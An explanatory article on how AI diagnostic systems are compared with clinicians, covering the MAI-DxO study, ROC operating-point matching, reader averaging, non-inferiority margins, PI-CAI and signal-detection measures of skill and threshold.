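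A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and answers only what it is asked. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice. Physicians checked 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. A second model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as correct. When the second model disagreed with physicians, it was mostly too strict, so it probably didn't inflate the system's score.

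MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for consistency. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed between 80% and 86% of the cases correctly, depending on how much it could spend on tests.

The comparison group was 21 physicians from Britain and the United States, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window and could take as long as they liked, although the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case and were right 20% of the time. The best physician was right 41% of the time. If all 21 had been equally able, the highest score would probably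 have been about a third by chance, so some were probably better than others.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. This rule kept them from finding the published answers, but it also took away tools that doctors use at work.

In October 2026, Microsoft's researchers published a new version of their study in *Science*. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The earlier study had found it four times as accurate. The system's score had hardly changed, and most of the difference came from letting physicians look things up. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches.

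| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists without references, journal cases | 20% | 22% |
| Generalists with references, journal cases | not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 80% to 86% | 83% |
| Generalists, emergency cases | not tested | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | not tested | 80% |

The other major change was the use of emergency cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers turned 325 emergency department admission records into the same kind of exercise. These cases are closer to ordinary medicine than the journal cases, and the physicians did better on them, while the system did slightly worse. Its lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still very large.

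The emergency cases also provide stronger evidence than the journal cases, because hospital records have no published discussion that a model could have memorised or a doctor could find. The physicians judged only the 56 journal cases that the researchers held back in 2025. Most of these had appeared after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the older cases. That safeguard weakens as models are updated. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the best results in the new study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose training data may well include journal cases from 2024 and 2025.

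Allowing web searches creates the opposite risk, that a physician will find the journal article itself. This would have raised the physicians' score and made the system's lead look smaller than it was, so it can't explain that lead.

The more serious limitation is the choice of clinicians. IT之家 notes that specialists or teams from several specialties usually handle cases like these, but none took part. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many fields that no single specialist would suit them all. They ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or whole hospital teams. MAI-DxO imitates a panel of five doctors, so a lone generalist working in a chat window seems a weak comparison.

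The journal cases couldn't settle that question, even if the researchers looked up how the original hospitals had done. The correct diagnosis in each case is the one the patient's own doctors eventually reached, so those doctors would score close to 100% by definition. A fair test would need new teams of specialists who work through the same steps without knowing the answer and can consult each other, as the five simulated doctors do.

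The existing comparison is already the relevant one for patients who can see only a general practitioner, and Nori and colleagues say remote and under-resourced places are the most likely to benefit. It is harder to predict whether the lead would hold in a large hospital. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where doctors can examine patients and call in specialists.

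## Setting a yes-or-no judgement against a model's curve

Because a classifier has an ROC curve and a clinician who answers yes or no has only one point, researchers have to choose a point on the curve before comparing the two. That choice can change which one does better in the comparison.

### Moving the classifier to the reader's level

In the invented clinic of 1,000 patients, the classifier with its threshold at 0.3 found ten more diseased patients than Reader B but raised 30 more false alarms, so these results don't show which is better. Researchers can adjust the classifier's threshold until its specificity matches the reader's, so that both raise the same number of false alarms, and then compare how many diseased patients each finds. Alternatively, they can match sensitivity, so that both find the same number of diseased patients, and compare false alarms.

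Reading along the straight lines between the classifier's known operating points gives these results:

| | Diseased found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40 | 30 |
| Classifier at Reader A's specificity | 55 | 30 |
| Classifier at Reader A's sensitivity | 40 | 14 |
| Reader B | 70 | 60 |
| Classifier at Reader B's specificity | 68 | 60 |
| Classifier at Reader B's sensitivity | 70 | 66 |

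The classifier easily outperforms Reader A but is slightly worse than Reader B, even though its sensitivity at the original threshold was ten points higher than B's. On the ROC plot, A's point lies below the curve and B's lies just above it. Many studies therefore plot each reader as a point alongside the model's curve, and count the points below the curve as readers the model can outperform.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* shows how comparing unmatched operating points can mislead. The study compared licensed software with routine radiologist readings for 959 men, 830 of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, and the software had 91.3% and 37.2%. They were about equally good at telling men with clinically significant cancer from the others, and mainly differed in how readily they called a scan suspicious.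 The two AUCs were 0.763 and 0.739, a difference that chance could explain, and both operating points lie close to a single curve. Sensitivity and specificity alone could lead a reader to prefer the radiologists for avoiding missed cancers or the software for avoiding false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the answers

A drawback of matching the classifier's sensitivity to the readers' is that its threshold has to be chosen after they have read the test cases, using the test answers. The readers get no such chance to adjust their own judgements.

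The advantage is largest when researchers choose whichever threshold gives the best result on the test cases. They commonly choose the one that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Suppose a classifier gives random scores to 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. Its sensitivity and specificity would average 50% at any threshold fixed beforehand, but about 56% at the best threshold for those 100 patients, because some threshold nearly always looks good by luck.

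Matching the classifier to the reader's level is a milder problem than choosing the threshold that gives the classifier's best result. But a hospital has to choose a threshold from earlier patients and use it on new ones, and matching skips that step. A different scanner could raise all the scores and double the false alarms without changing the AUC.

A threshold fixed in advance tests that step. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a British study of 252 men at six sites, set its software's threshold beforehand at a risk score of 3.5. The software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 67%, against 99% and 73% for the radiologists' original readings. The software was worse on both measures, so the result is easy to interpret. More often, each side is better on one measure, as with Reader B, and a matched comparison is needed as well. A study can report both, since the fixed threshold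 shows the performance a hospital would get and the matched comparison shows which side separates the patients better.

### Giving readers a curve of their own

Researchers can also ask readers how confident they are. The pathologists in CAMELYON16 rated each slide on a five-step scale, so their AUCs could be calculated. Counting only the top step as a positive call gives one operating point, and counting the top two gives another, with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Five steps give four points, enough to draw a rough curve.

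Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, give two reasons for using curves to assess readers in radiology. Readers can distinguish several levels of suspicion, and the level at which they act varies with the person, how common the disease is, and the drawbacks and benefits they have in mind. A curve allows a comparison that doesn't depend on each reader's threshold.

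One objection to using confidence ratings is that most clinicians never give them at work. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point to a study in which radiologists scored lung nodules on a 100-point scale, although in practice they report only whether nodules are present. In a blog post about the paper, Oakden-Rayner cites a review of 51 reader studies, all of which used confidence scores, including 31 on tasks where clinicians don't normally use them. Readers who have to give scores tend to cluster them at the two ends of the scale. Mallett and colleagues concluded that the scores in their polyp study violated so many of the assumptions behind the AUC that it was inappropriate to use.

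Crowding can lower a reader's AUC without any change in skill. Suppose Reader B gives every suspicious patient 100 and everyone else 0. The ratings then yield a single operating point. Joining that point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.82, while drawing a smooth symmetric curve through it gives 0.92. The classifier's area is 0.91, so it would appear far ahead of Reader B if the researchers used straight lines and slightly behind if they used the smooth curve.

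Confidence ratings are easier to justify where clinicians already give them in routine practice. Radiologists grade prostate MRI scans from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and many grade mammograms in a similar way.

### Why averaging readers understates them

When a study has several readers who answer only yes or no, reporting their average sensitivity and average specificity makes them look worse than they are. According to a review that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite, at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI models reported these averages.

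Suppose one reader has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and another has 60% and 95%. Their average is 77.5% on both measures. To see how good they are, we can assume that the signs of disease have a bell-shaped distribution among healthy patients and an equally wide one, shifted upwards, among diseased patients, which gives a symmetric ROC curve.

The first reader's 95% sensitivity puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the average diseased patient, and the 60% specificity puts it 0.25 standard deviations above the average healthy patient. The two averages are therefore about 1.9 standard deviations apart. The second reader's figures give the same distance, so the two readers are equally able and differ only in where they set the threshold. A third reader of the same ability who set it halfway, 0.95 standard deviations from each average, would have a sensitivity and specificity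 of about 83%. Averaging the two readers' figures gives 77.5% on both measures, which is 5.5 points lower and understates the ability of both readers.

A model with a symmetric curve that passes through 80% on both measures would seem to outperform the average of the two readers by 2.5 points on each. But it does worse than either reader when matched to that reader's stronger measure. At 95% sensitivity, its specificity is only 52%, against the first reader's 60%, and at 95% specificity, its sensitivity is 52%, against the second reader's 60%.

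Averaging the readers' sensitivities and specificities understates their performance, because an ROC curve bulges towards the top left corner and a point halfway between two points on the curve falls below it. The error grows as the readers' thresholds differ more. It favours the model, because nobody averages the model's operating points in this way.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's remedy comes from meta-analysis, where researchers pool studies that report different sensitivities and specificities for the same test. They treat each reader as a small study and fit a summary ROC curve through the readers' points, allowing for the tendency of sensitivity to rise as specificity falls. The area under this curve can then be set beside the model's AUC. They applied the method to several well-known comparisons:

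| Task | Readers | Model's AUC | Readers' summary AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Finding any abnormality on knee MRI | radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Finding pneumonia on chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

The skin cancer result changes most. In Esteva and colleagues' original study, the average dermatologist was below the model's curve. In the reanalysis, the dermatologists as a group are ahead of the model, and only four of the 22 are worse than the "average" dermatologist. The knee result agrees with the original finding of no significant difference. For pneumonia, the original researchers reported that CheXNet was significantly better than the radiologists, but in the reanalysis its AUC falls well inside the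 radiologists' wide interval.

These figures are approximate. For most of the studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each reader's sensitivity and specificity by eye from published plots. The area also includes parts of the curve where no reader's results fell, so it depends partly on the curve's assumed shape. Oakden-Rayner also acknowledges that treating each reader as a separate study makes the intervals too narrow, because all the readers in a study usually judge the same cases. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that the skin cancer model had not outperformed the average dermatologist, but weaker evidence that the dermatologists were better.

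The one study they had raw data for, by Tschandl and colleagues, supports the general point. Its 301 readers each judged 28 skin images, and their averages fell well below the summary curves for their different levels of experience.

### Letting both cases and readers vary

The pneumonia study had only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, so different radiologists or X-rays could have given a different result. A multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

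Suppose four radiologists judge the same 100 diseased patients and find 60, 70, 80 and 90 of them, an average sensitivity of 75%. Because there are only four radiologists and they differ widely, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the spread between them is about 54% to 96%. If a model found 82 of the patients, the study couldn't show whether it is better than radiologists in general. A common shortcut is to add up the readings as if one person had judged 400 patients, which narrows the interval to about 71% to 79% and makes the model look clearly better. Even the wider interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of patients. If these 100 happened to be unusually hard to diagnose, all four radiologists would have scored low together, and the spread between them would not reveal it.

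The Obuchowski-Rockette method is a standard way to deal with both problems. It calculates the AUC, sensitivity or specificity separately for each reader, measures how much the readers differ, and allows for the correlation between their errors that comes from judging the same patients. The result applies to readers and patients like those in the study, whereas the shortcut's result applies at best to those four people.

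Comparing a model with a group of readers needs a variation on this, because there is only one model. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* describes a method that treats the model as an extra reader and estimates how it differs from the rest. An earlier version let the readers vary but treated the cases as fixed. Letting the cases vary too gave larger p-values and wider intervals, so some differences that looked significant under the earlier version might not be significant under the newer one.

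Adding readers doesn't make up for a lack of cases. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports a comparison with 552 readers in which the AI and the average reader performed about equally, with 90% to 91% sensitivity and 76% to 77% specificity. With so many readers, who happened to take part hardly affects their average. But the test included only 70 breasts with cancer, so the AI's sensitivity could easily be seven points higher or lower on another set of cases.

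### How much worse counts as no worse

Many developers want to show only that a model is no worse than clinicians, perhaps because it is quicker or cheaper. As the head impulse study showed, finding no significant difference isn't enough to establish that.

In a non-inferiority test, researchers start by assuming that the model is unacceptably worse than the clinicians, and look for evidence against this. Before the study, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. They then subtract the clinicians' result from the model's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies above minus the margin, they conclude that the model is non-inferior. If it also lies above zero, they conclude that the model is superior. With a margin of five points, an interval from −4 to +3 shows non-inferiority, one from −7 to +3 is inconclusive, and one from +2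 to +8 shows superiority.

Whether software counts as non-inferior depends on the margin. The British prostate study used a margin of 10%, and its researchers concluded that the software, with an AUC of 0.91, was non-inferior to the radiologists, with 0.95. Among 252 men, the software's lower sensitivity and specificity amount to about three more missed cancers and ten more false alarms. Part of that gap may be verification bias, because men with a negative MRI and no biopsy counted as healthy. Still, the software did worse on every measure, which a reader would not guess from the word "non-inferior" alone.

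Averaging readers' results makes a margin more generous than it looks. The two readers' average in the example was 5.5 points below their real ability, so a model allowed to be five points worse than that average could be 10.5 points worse than the readers.

### PI-CAI

PI-CAI, a large study of prostate cancer detection on MRI, combined matched operating points, a multi-reader analysis and a non-inferiority test. In *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) trained and tuned an AI system on 9,207 scans from the Netherlands to find cancers of grade group 2 or higher, then tested it on 1,000 other scans from the Netherlands and Norway. The reference standard was biopsy or surgical samples and at least three years of follow-up.

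The study compared the AI with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 of the test scans, 133 of them from men with significant cancer. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024) describe the readings in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Readers and scans were split at random into four blocks, so each radiologist read about 100 scans and the study needed about 6,200 readings instead of 24,800. The radiologists gave each suspicious area a PI-RADS score, as they would at work, and also rated each man's chance of significant cancer from 0 to 100. The study drew a curve from these ratings and counted a PI-RADS score of 3 or more as a yes.

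The AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists had 0.86. The margin was 0.05, and the confidence interval for the difference started at 0.02 in the AI's favour, so the AI was non-inferior and also superior. Saha and colleagues then matched the AI to the radiologists' average operating point in both directions. The counts here follow from their percentages:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found, of 133 | False alarms, of 267 |
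|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' average | 89.4% | 57.7% | 119 | 113 |
| AI at the same specificity | about 96% | 57.7% | 127 or 128 | 113 |
| AI at the same sensitivity | 89.4% | about 79% | 119 | 56 |

The same difference in skill can look modest or dramatic, depending on where on the AI's curve the comparison is made. The AI finds eight or nine more cancers than the clinician at equal specificity, and raises half as many false alarms at equal sensitivity. A hospital could not have both gains in full, because each requires a different threshold.

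The radiologists' operating point is an average over 62 people, so it understates their performance, though probably not by much. On a symmetric curve with an area of 0.86, a specificity of 57.7% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 91%, compared with the radiologists' average of 89.4%. That difference would account for only a small part of the AI's lead.

The comparison with everyday care gave a different result. Saha and colleagues compared the AI with the original hospital readings on all 1,000 test scans. Those readings were made with the patient's history and advice from colleagues. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9% and the hospitals' was 69.0%. The published summary describes non-inferiority as "not confirmed", but it also gives an interval for the difference that reached only −0.04, inside the margin of −0.05, and a p-value below 0.001. By the rule the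 researchers describe, the AI passed. The hospital readings also had an advantage, because they determined which men got a targeted biopsy. The follow-up reduces that bias but may not remove it.

A sister study, *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), used much the same design for CT scans of the pancreas. Its AI had an AUC of 0.92 on 391 patients, against 0.88 for 68 radiologists, and was again both non-inferior and superior.

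### What followed PI-CAI

PI-CAI's matched results depend on the radiologists' average operating point, which was different in the next study. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, gave 360 other scans from the same hospitals to 61 readers. Without AI, these readers had a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 46.7%, compared with 88.6% and 58.6% for the PI-CAI panel reading the same type of scan. In both studies, about a third of the men had significant cancer, so the new readers were probably quicker to call a scan suspicious. A threshold that matched the AI to the first panel would not have matched it to the second. The AUCs differed less between the studies. In the second study, they were 0.882 for the readers without AI, 0.916 for the readers with AI, and 0.947 for the AI alone.

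*Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) set two thresholds on 100 scans separate from the test cases, one above which the AI would call cancer and one below which it would rule cancer out. It then simulated the workflow on the 400 scans from the PI-CAI reader study, with the AI deciding the clear cases and using the radiologists' recorded answers for the rest. The AI handled 195 of the 400. Specificity rose from 57.7% to 69.2%, while sensitivity went from 89.4% to 89.0%. This gain is more realistic than the one in the matched comparison, but it comes from the same patients and readers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

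In a Swedish screening trial, radiologists did better than a network compared at the same sensitivity. Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, trained a standard type of network on 1,086 scans and tested it on 268. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 93%, the network had a specificity of 52% and raised 114 false alarms, while the radiologists had a specificity of 76% and raised about 57.

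The test set had only 29 cancers, so 93% sensitivity meant detecting 27 of them, and the threshold depended on the score of a single scan, the one that ranked 27th among the cancers. If that scan had scored higher, the network's specificity might have been much better. The published interval for the specificity, 46% to 59%, is about as wide as the 239 cancer-free scans alone would make it, so it seems to leave out this uncertainty. The reference standard also somewhat favoured the radiologists. Four of the 29 cancers were not confirmed by biopsy, and were included because the radiologists had rated the scan 4 or 5 and a second look supported the diagnosis. But the radiologists did better than the network at all three PI-RADS cut-offs, by 37 points of specificity at the middle one, so the direction of the result is probably right. The network had far less training data than the PI-CAI system,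 and the result doesn't show how that system would do in screening.

*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for testing a newer system, PI-CAI-2B, on 2,010 men from three trials, two of them screening trials. Matching the radiologists' sensitivity would not work there because most men with a negative MRI had no biopsy. The cancers radiologists missed can't be counted, so their sensitivity would appear to be close to 100%. Matching specificity has a different problem. Radiologists who act on a PI-RADS score of 3 have a specificity of about 58%, and if 30% of men have cancer, even a nearly perfect model set to that specificity would classify only about 70% of men correctly.

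The protocol therefore uses the threshold that maximises Youden's index, but only for the test, and recommends that each hospital choose its own threshold for practice. It also replaces non-inferiority with interchangeability, meaning that the AI agrees with the final diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. From the 62 PI-CAI readers, Saha and colleagues estimate that a radiologist would agree with the final diagnosis for 67.5% of the men in the trial of ordinary diagnosis. With a margin of five percentage points, the AI passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its agreement rate is above 62.5%.

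That bar is too low to show much. In that trial, 30% of the 476 men had significant cancer, so a program that called every man healthy would agree with the final diagnosis for 70% of them. The lower end of its interval would be about 66%, high enough to pass. It would pass more easily in the two screening trials, where 17% and 4% of the men had significant cancer. The protocol also calls for reporting sensitivity and specificity, which would expose such a program because its sensitivity would be zero. Those figures will be better evidence about PI-CAI-2B than whether it passes the test.

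## Conservative and aggressive error patterns

A conservative reader diagnoses disease less readily than an aggressive one, and so misses more patients but raises fewer false alarms. A classifier can be either, depending on where its developers set its threshold. The distinction matters because a threshold is much easier to change than skill. If a classifier finds more cancers than a radiologist only because it flags more scans as suspicious, the radiologist could find more too by doing the same.

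Clinicians sometimes use these words the opposite way. To many doctors, the conservative choice is the one that avoids missing a cancer, so they call a reader conservative for ordering a biopsy of every doubtful mole. Two recent publications use "cautious" in opposite senses. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive Risk Stratification Based on Renal Tubular Injury Phenotypes*, describe clinicians as more cautious when they raised fewer false alarms and missed more disease. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, describes physicians as more cautious because they accepted false alarms to avoid missing cancers. It is safer to compare the numbers of false alarms and missed cases than to rely on these labels.

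The pattern also depends on which diagnosis counts as positive. In the head impulse study, where neuritis was the positive diagnosis, a reader whose error rates looked conservative would have been quick to diagnose stroke. A physician can also be conservative about one disease and aggressive about another in the same test. The 19 physicians who classified muscle recordings for Seliverstova and colleagues labelled 44% of them as nerve disease and 23% as muscle disease, although the expert panel put a third of the recordings in each group.

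### Measuring skill and reluctance separately

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people make uncertain yes-or-no judgements. It starts from the previous section's two equally wide bell curves, which describe the strength of the evidence for disease in healthy and in diseased patients. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures skill, because the better a reader separates the two groups, the less the curves overlap. The two equally able readers in the previous section's example both had a d′ of about 1.9.

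Sensitivity and specificity are enough to calculate d′. The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(98%) is about 2, and percentages below 50% give negative values. If the threshold lies t standard deviations above the average healthy patient, the share of healthy patients below it is the specificity, so z(specificity) = t. The average diseased patient lies d′ − t above the threshold, so z(sensitivity) = d′ − t. Adding the two removes t:

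d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

A second measure, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, which is d′/2. Subtracting d′/2 from t gives:

c = (z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)) / 2

A reader with a positive c is conservative, and one with a negative c is aggressive. When c is zero, sensitivity and specificity are equal, but this isn't necessarily the best threshold. The best threshold depends on how common the disease is and how much harm each type of error does.

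Reader B in the invented clinic had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 93.3%. The z values are 0.52 and 1.50, so d′ is about 2.0 and c is about 0.5. The other figures follow in the same way:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40% | 97% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reader B | 70% | 93% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 98% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 80% | 90% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
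| Classifier, threshold 0.1 | 95% | 70% | 2.2 | −0.6 |

The classifier's d′ hardly changes as its threshold moves, while c goes from clearly conservative to clearly aggressive. Reader A is more conservative than Reader B and also worse at distinguishing diseased from non-diseased patients. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier is as conservative as Reader A but detects 10 more diseased patients and produces 12 fewer false alarms.

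### A model that seemed better at finding eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Screening programmes photograph the back of the eye and refer patients whose damage is moderate or worse. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared a deep learning system with 47 general ophthalmologists from nine hospitals in China on 300 such photographs. The reference standard was the majority opinion of five retinal specialists, who judged that 45 showed referable retinopathy. About 90 of the other 255 showed glaucoma or macular degeneration.

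The ophthalmologists' result in this table is their majority vote:

| | Retinopathy found, of 45 | Others cleared, of 255 | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 44 | 236 | 97.8% | 92.5% | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| Ophthalmologists | 41 | 254 | 91.1% | 99.6% | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The model missed one case and the ophthalmologists missed four, but it also raised 19 false alarms to their one. Its higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that it was better at finding the disease, and the d′ values don't show that it was more skilled. The model was mildly aggressive, while the ophthalmologists were conservative. If the bell curves are a fair description, raising the model's threshold until it gave one false alarm would have reduced the number of cases it found to about 35.

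This result depends on very few photographs. If the ophthalmologists had raised four false alarms instead of one, their d′ would have been 3.5, the same as the model's. If the model had missed two cases instead of one, its d′ would have been 3.1. The standard error of the difference in d′ is roughly 0.6, larger than the difference itself. The difference in c is about three times its standard error. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the model and the ophthalmologists had different thresholds, but no real evidence about which was more skilled.

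The published AUCs, 0.990 for the model and 0.954 for the ophthalmologists, give a different impression. The ophthalmologists' AUC is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, which is the area under straight lines drawn through a single operating point. The model's AUC is calculated from its full range of scores. If it were also calculated from a single operating point, it would be 0.952.

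The model's errors are also consistent with a low threshold. Li and colleagues reviewed 18 of its false alarms, and ten showed only microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are the earliest sign of retinopathy. These patients had the disease, but not badly enough to be referred. The other eight had a different eye disease, and a higher threshold might not prevent those errors. Among the photographs that people often got wrong, ten of the 17 missed cases had signs of swelling at the centre of the retina.

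Patients don't get a vote of 47 doctors, however. The study's figures for individual readings imply an average sensitivity of about 90% and specificity of about 97%, which give a d′ of about 3.1 and a c of about 0.3. Pooling readers who have different thresholds lowers d′, so the typical ophthalmologist probably had a somewhat higher d′ than that. The model may well have been at least as skilled as one ophthalmologist, but its higher sensitivity doesn't establish that. Even the retinal specialists were conservative individually. They called diseased photographs positive in only 178 of 225 readings, and they raised six false alarms in 1,275 readings of the other photographs.

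### Clinicians who call too much disease

Lin and colleagues found a different pattern in children who had had a urinary infection with fever. Some of these children have vesicoureteral reflux, in which urine flows back from the bladder towards the kidneys. The reference standard was an X-ray examination that requires a catheter. The researchers trained a model to predict reflux from a gentler scan, which shows how well each part of the kidney takes up a radioactive tracer. Clinicians judged the same kind of scan, both one kidney at a time and with each child's two kidneys together.

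| Clinicians' task | Reflux found | False alarms | Misses | Correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kidney | 136 | 200 | 54 | 278 | 72% | 58% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Both kidneys | 115 | 41 | 61 | 129 | 65% | 76% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

On single kidneys the clinicians called reflux in half the scans, although only 28% of the kidneys had it, and 200 of their 336 positive calls were wrong. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a strategy to avoid missing disease, and the negative c is consistent with that. But the threshold explains only a small part of the false alarms. Readers with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would still have raised about 167, because at a d′ of 0.8 the scans of kidneys with and without reflux overlap heavily. The scan shows kidney damage rather than reflux itself, and some children have damage without reflux or reflux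 without damage.

The change on the two-kidney task may have occurred because the clinicians expected about half the cases to be positive in both tasks, since they called 50% positive in one and 45% in the other. That expectation would have been nearly right for children but far too high for single kidneys.

The two-kidney counts include 176 children with reflux and 170 without, but elsewhere the study reports 170 with and 176 without. If someone swapped the two groups when compiling the table, the clinicians were aggressive on this task too. The single-kidney counts can't have been swapped, because that would mean 478 refluxing kidneys in about 170 children, more than two each.

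The model did better, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 78% on both kidneys, which gives a d′ of 1.7 and a threshold close to neutral. Its figures are averages over ten versions of the model, tested on the 10% of children the researchers set aside, whereas the clinicians' counts cover all 346. Lin and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive.

Error patterns also differed in the study of skin lesions with 652 physicians. In classifying lesions as benign or malignant, the image-only version of PanDerm had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians, according to The ASCO Post. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82 for the model and 0.65 for the physicians. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity.

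Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) attributes this to physicians accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. The averages don't fit that explanation well. If balanced accuracy and specificity were calculated from the same readings, the physicians' sensitivity was about 65% and the model's about 70%. The model's d′ would then be about 2.1 and its c about 0.5, against 0.8 and zero for the physicians. On these figures, the average physician had a lower threshold than the model but did not find more cancers, because the model separated benign from malignant lesions better.

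That probably overstates the physicians' weakness, since averaging the results of 652 people with different thresholds lowers d′. A consensus of the physicians, which avoids much of this problem, had an AUC of 0.78 against the model's 0.91, so the model still seems to have done better on this question. The trade may be real for the experts. Their higher sensitivity could come from greater skill, a lower threshold or both, but they named the exact type of lesion more often than the model, which suggests skill was part of it.

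Lowering the threshold wouldn't necessarily catch the cancers that the model missed. McNulty reports that many of the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm seemed to be on the hands and feet, and that public training images may contain too few melanomas from these sites. If the model gives such a lesion a very low score, only an extremely low threshold would catch it, so developers would have to add training cases instead.

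### What moves a reader's threshold

Prevalence is the best-studied influence. Suppose a reader wants to make as few errors as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best threshold is then

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. For a reader with a d′ of 2, the best c is zero when half the patients are ill, and 1.1 when a tenth are. In breast cancer screening, there are only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At four per 1,000 the best c would be about 2.8, and the reader would find about 4% of the cancers.

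No radiologist reads mammograms that way, because a missed cancer is far worse than an extra appointment. But the rarity of cancer still raises their thresholds. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists during their ordinary work at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into routine screening under invented names. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, and none of them reported noticing anything unusual. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

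| The same 100 mammograms | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| In the laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were detectable. The increase in misses was statistically significant, but the fall in false alarms was small and could have been due to chance. The pattern is mainly the shift in threshold that Evans and colleagues expected. The d′ values also differ, but with 50 cancers and one clinic reading of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

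The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues concede this but argue that an unbiased version of the study is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of a day's screening mammograms showed cancer, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would take too long. They add that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses there.

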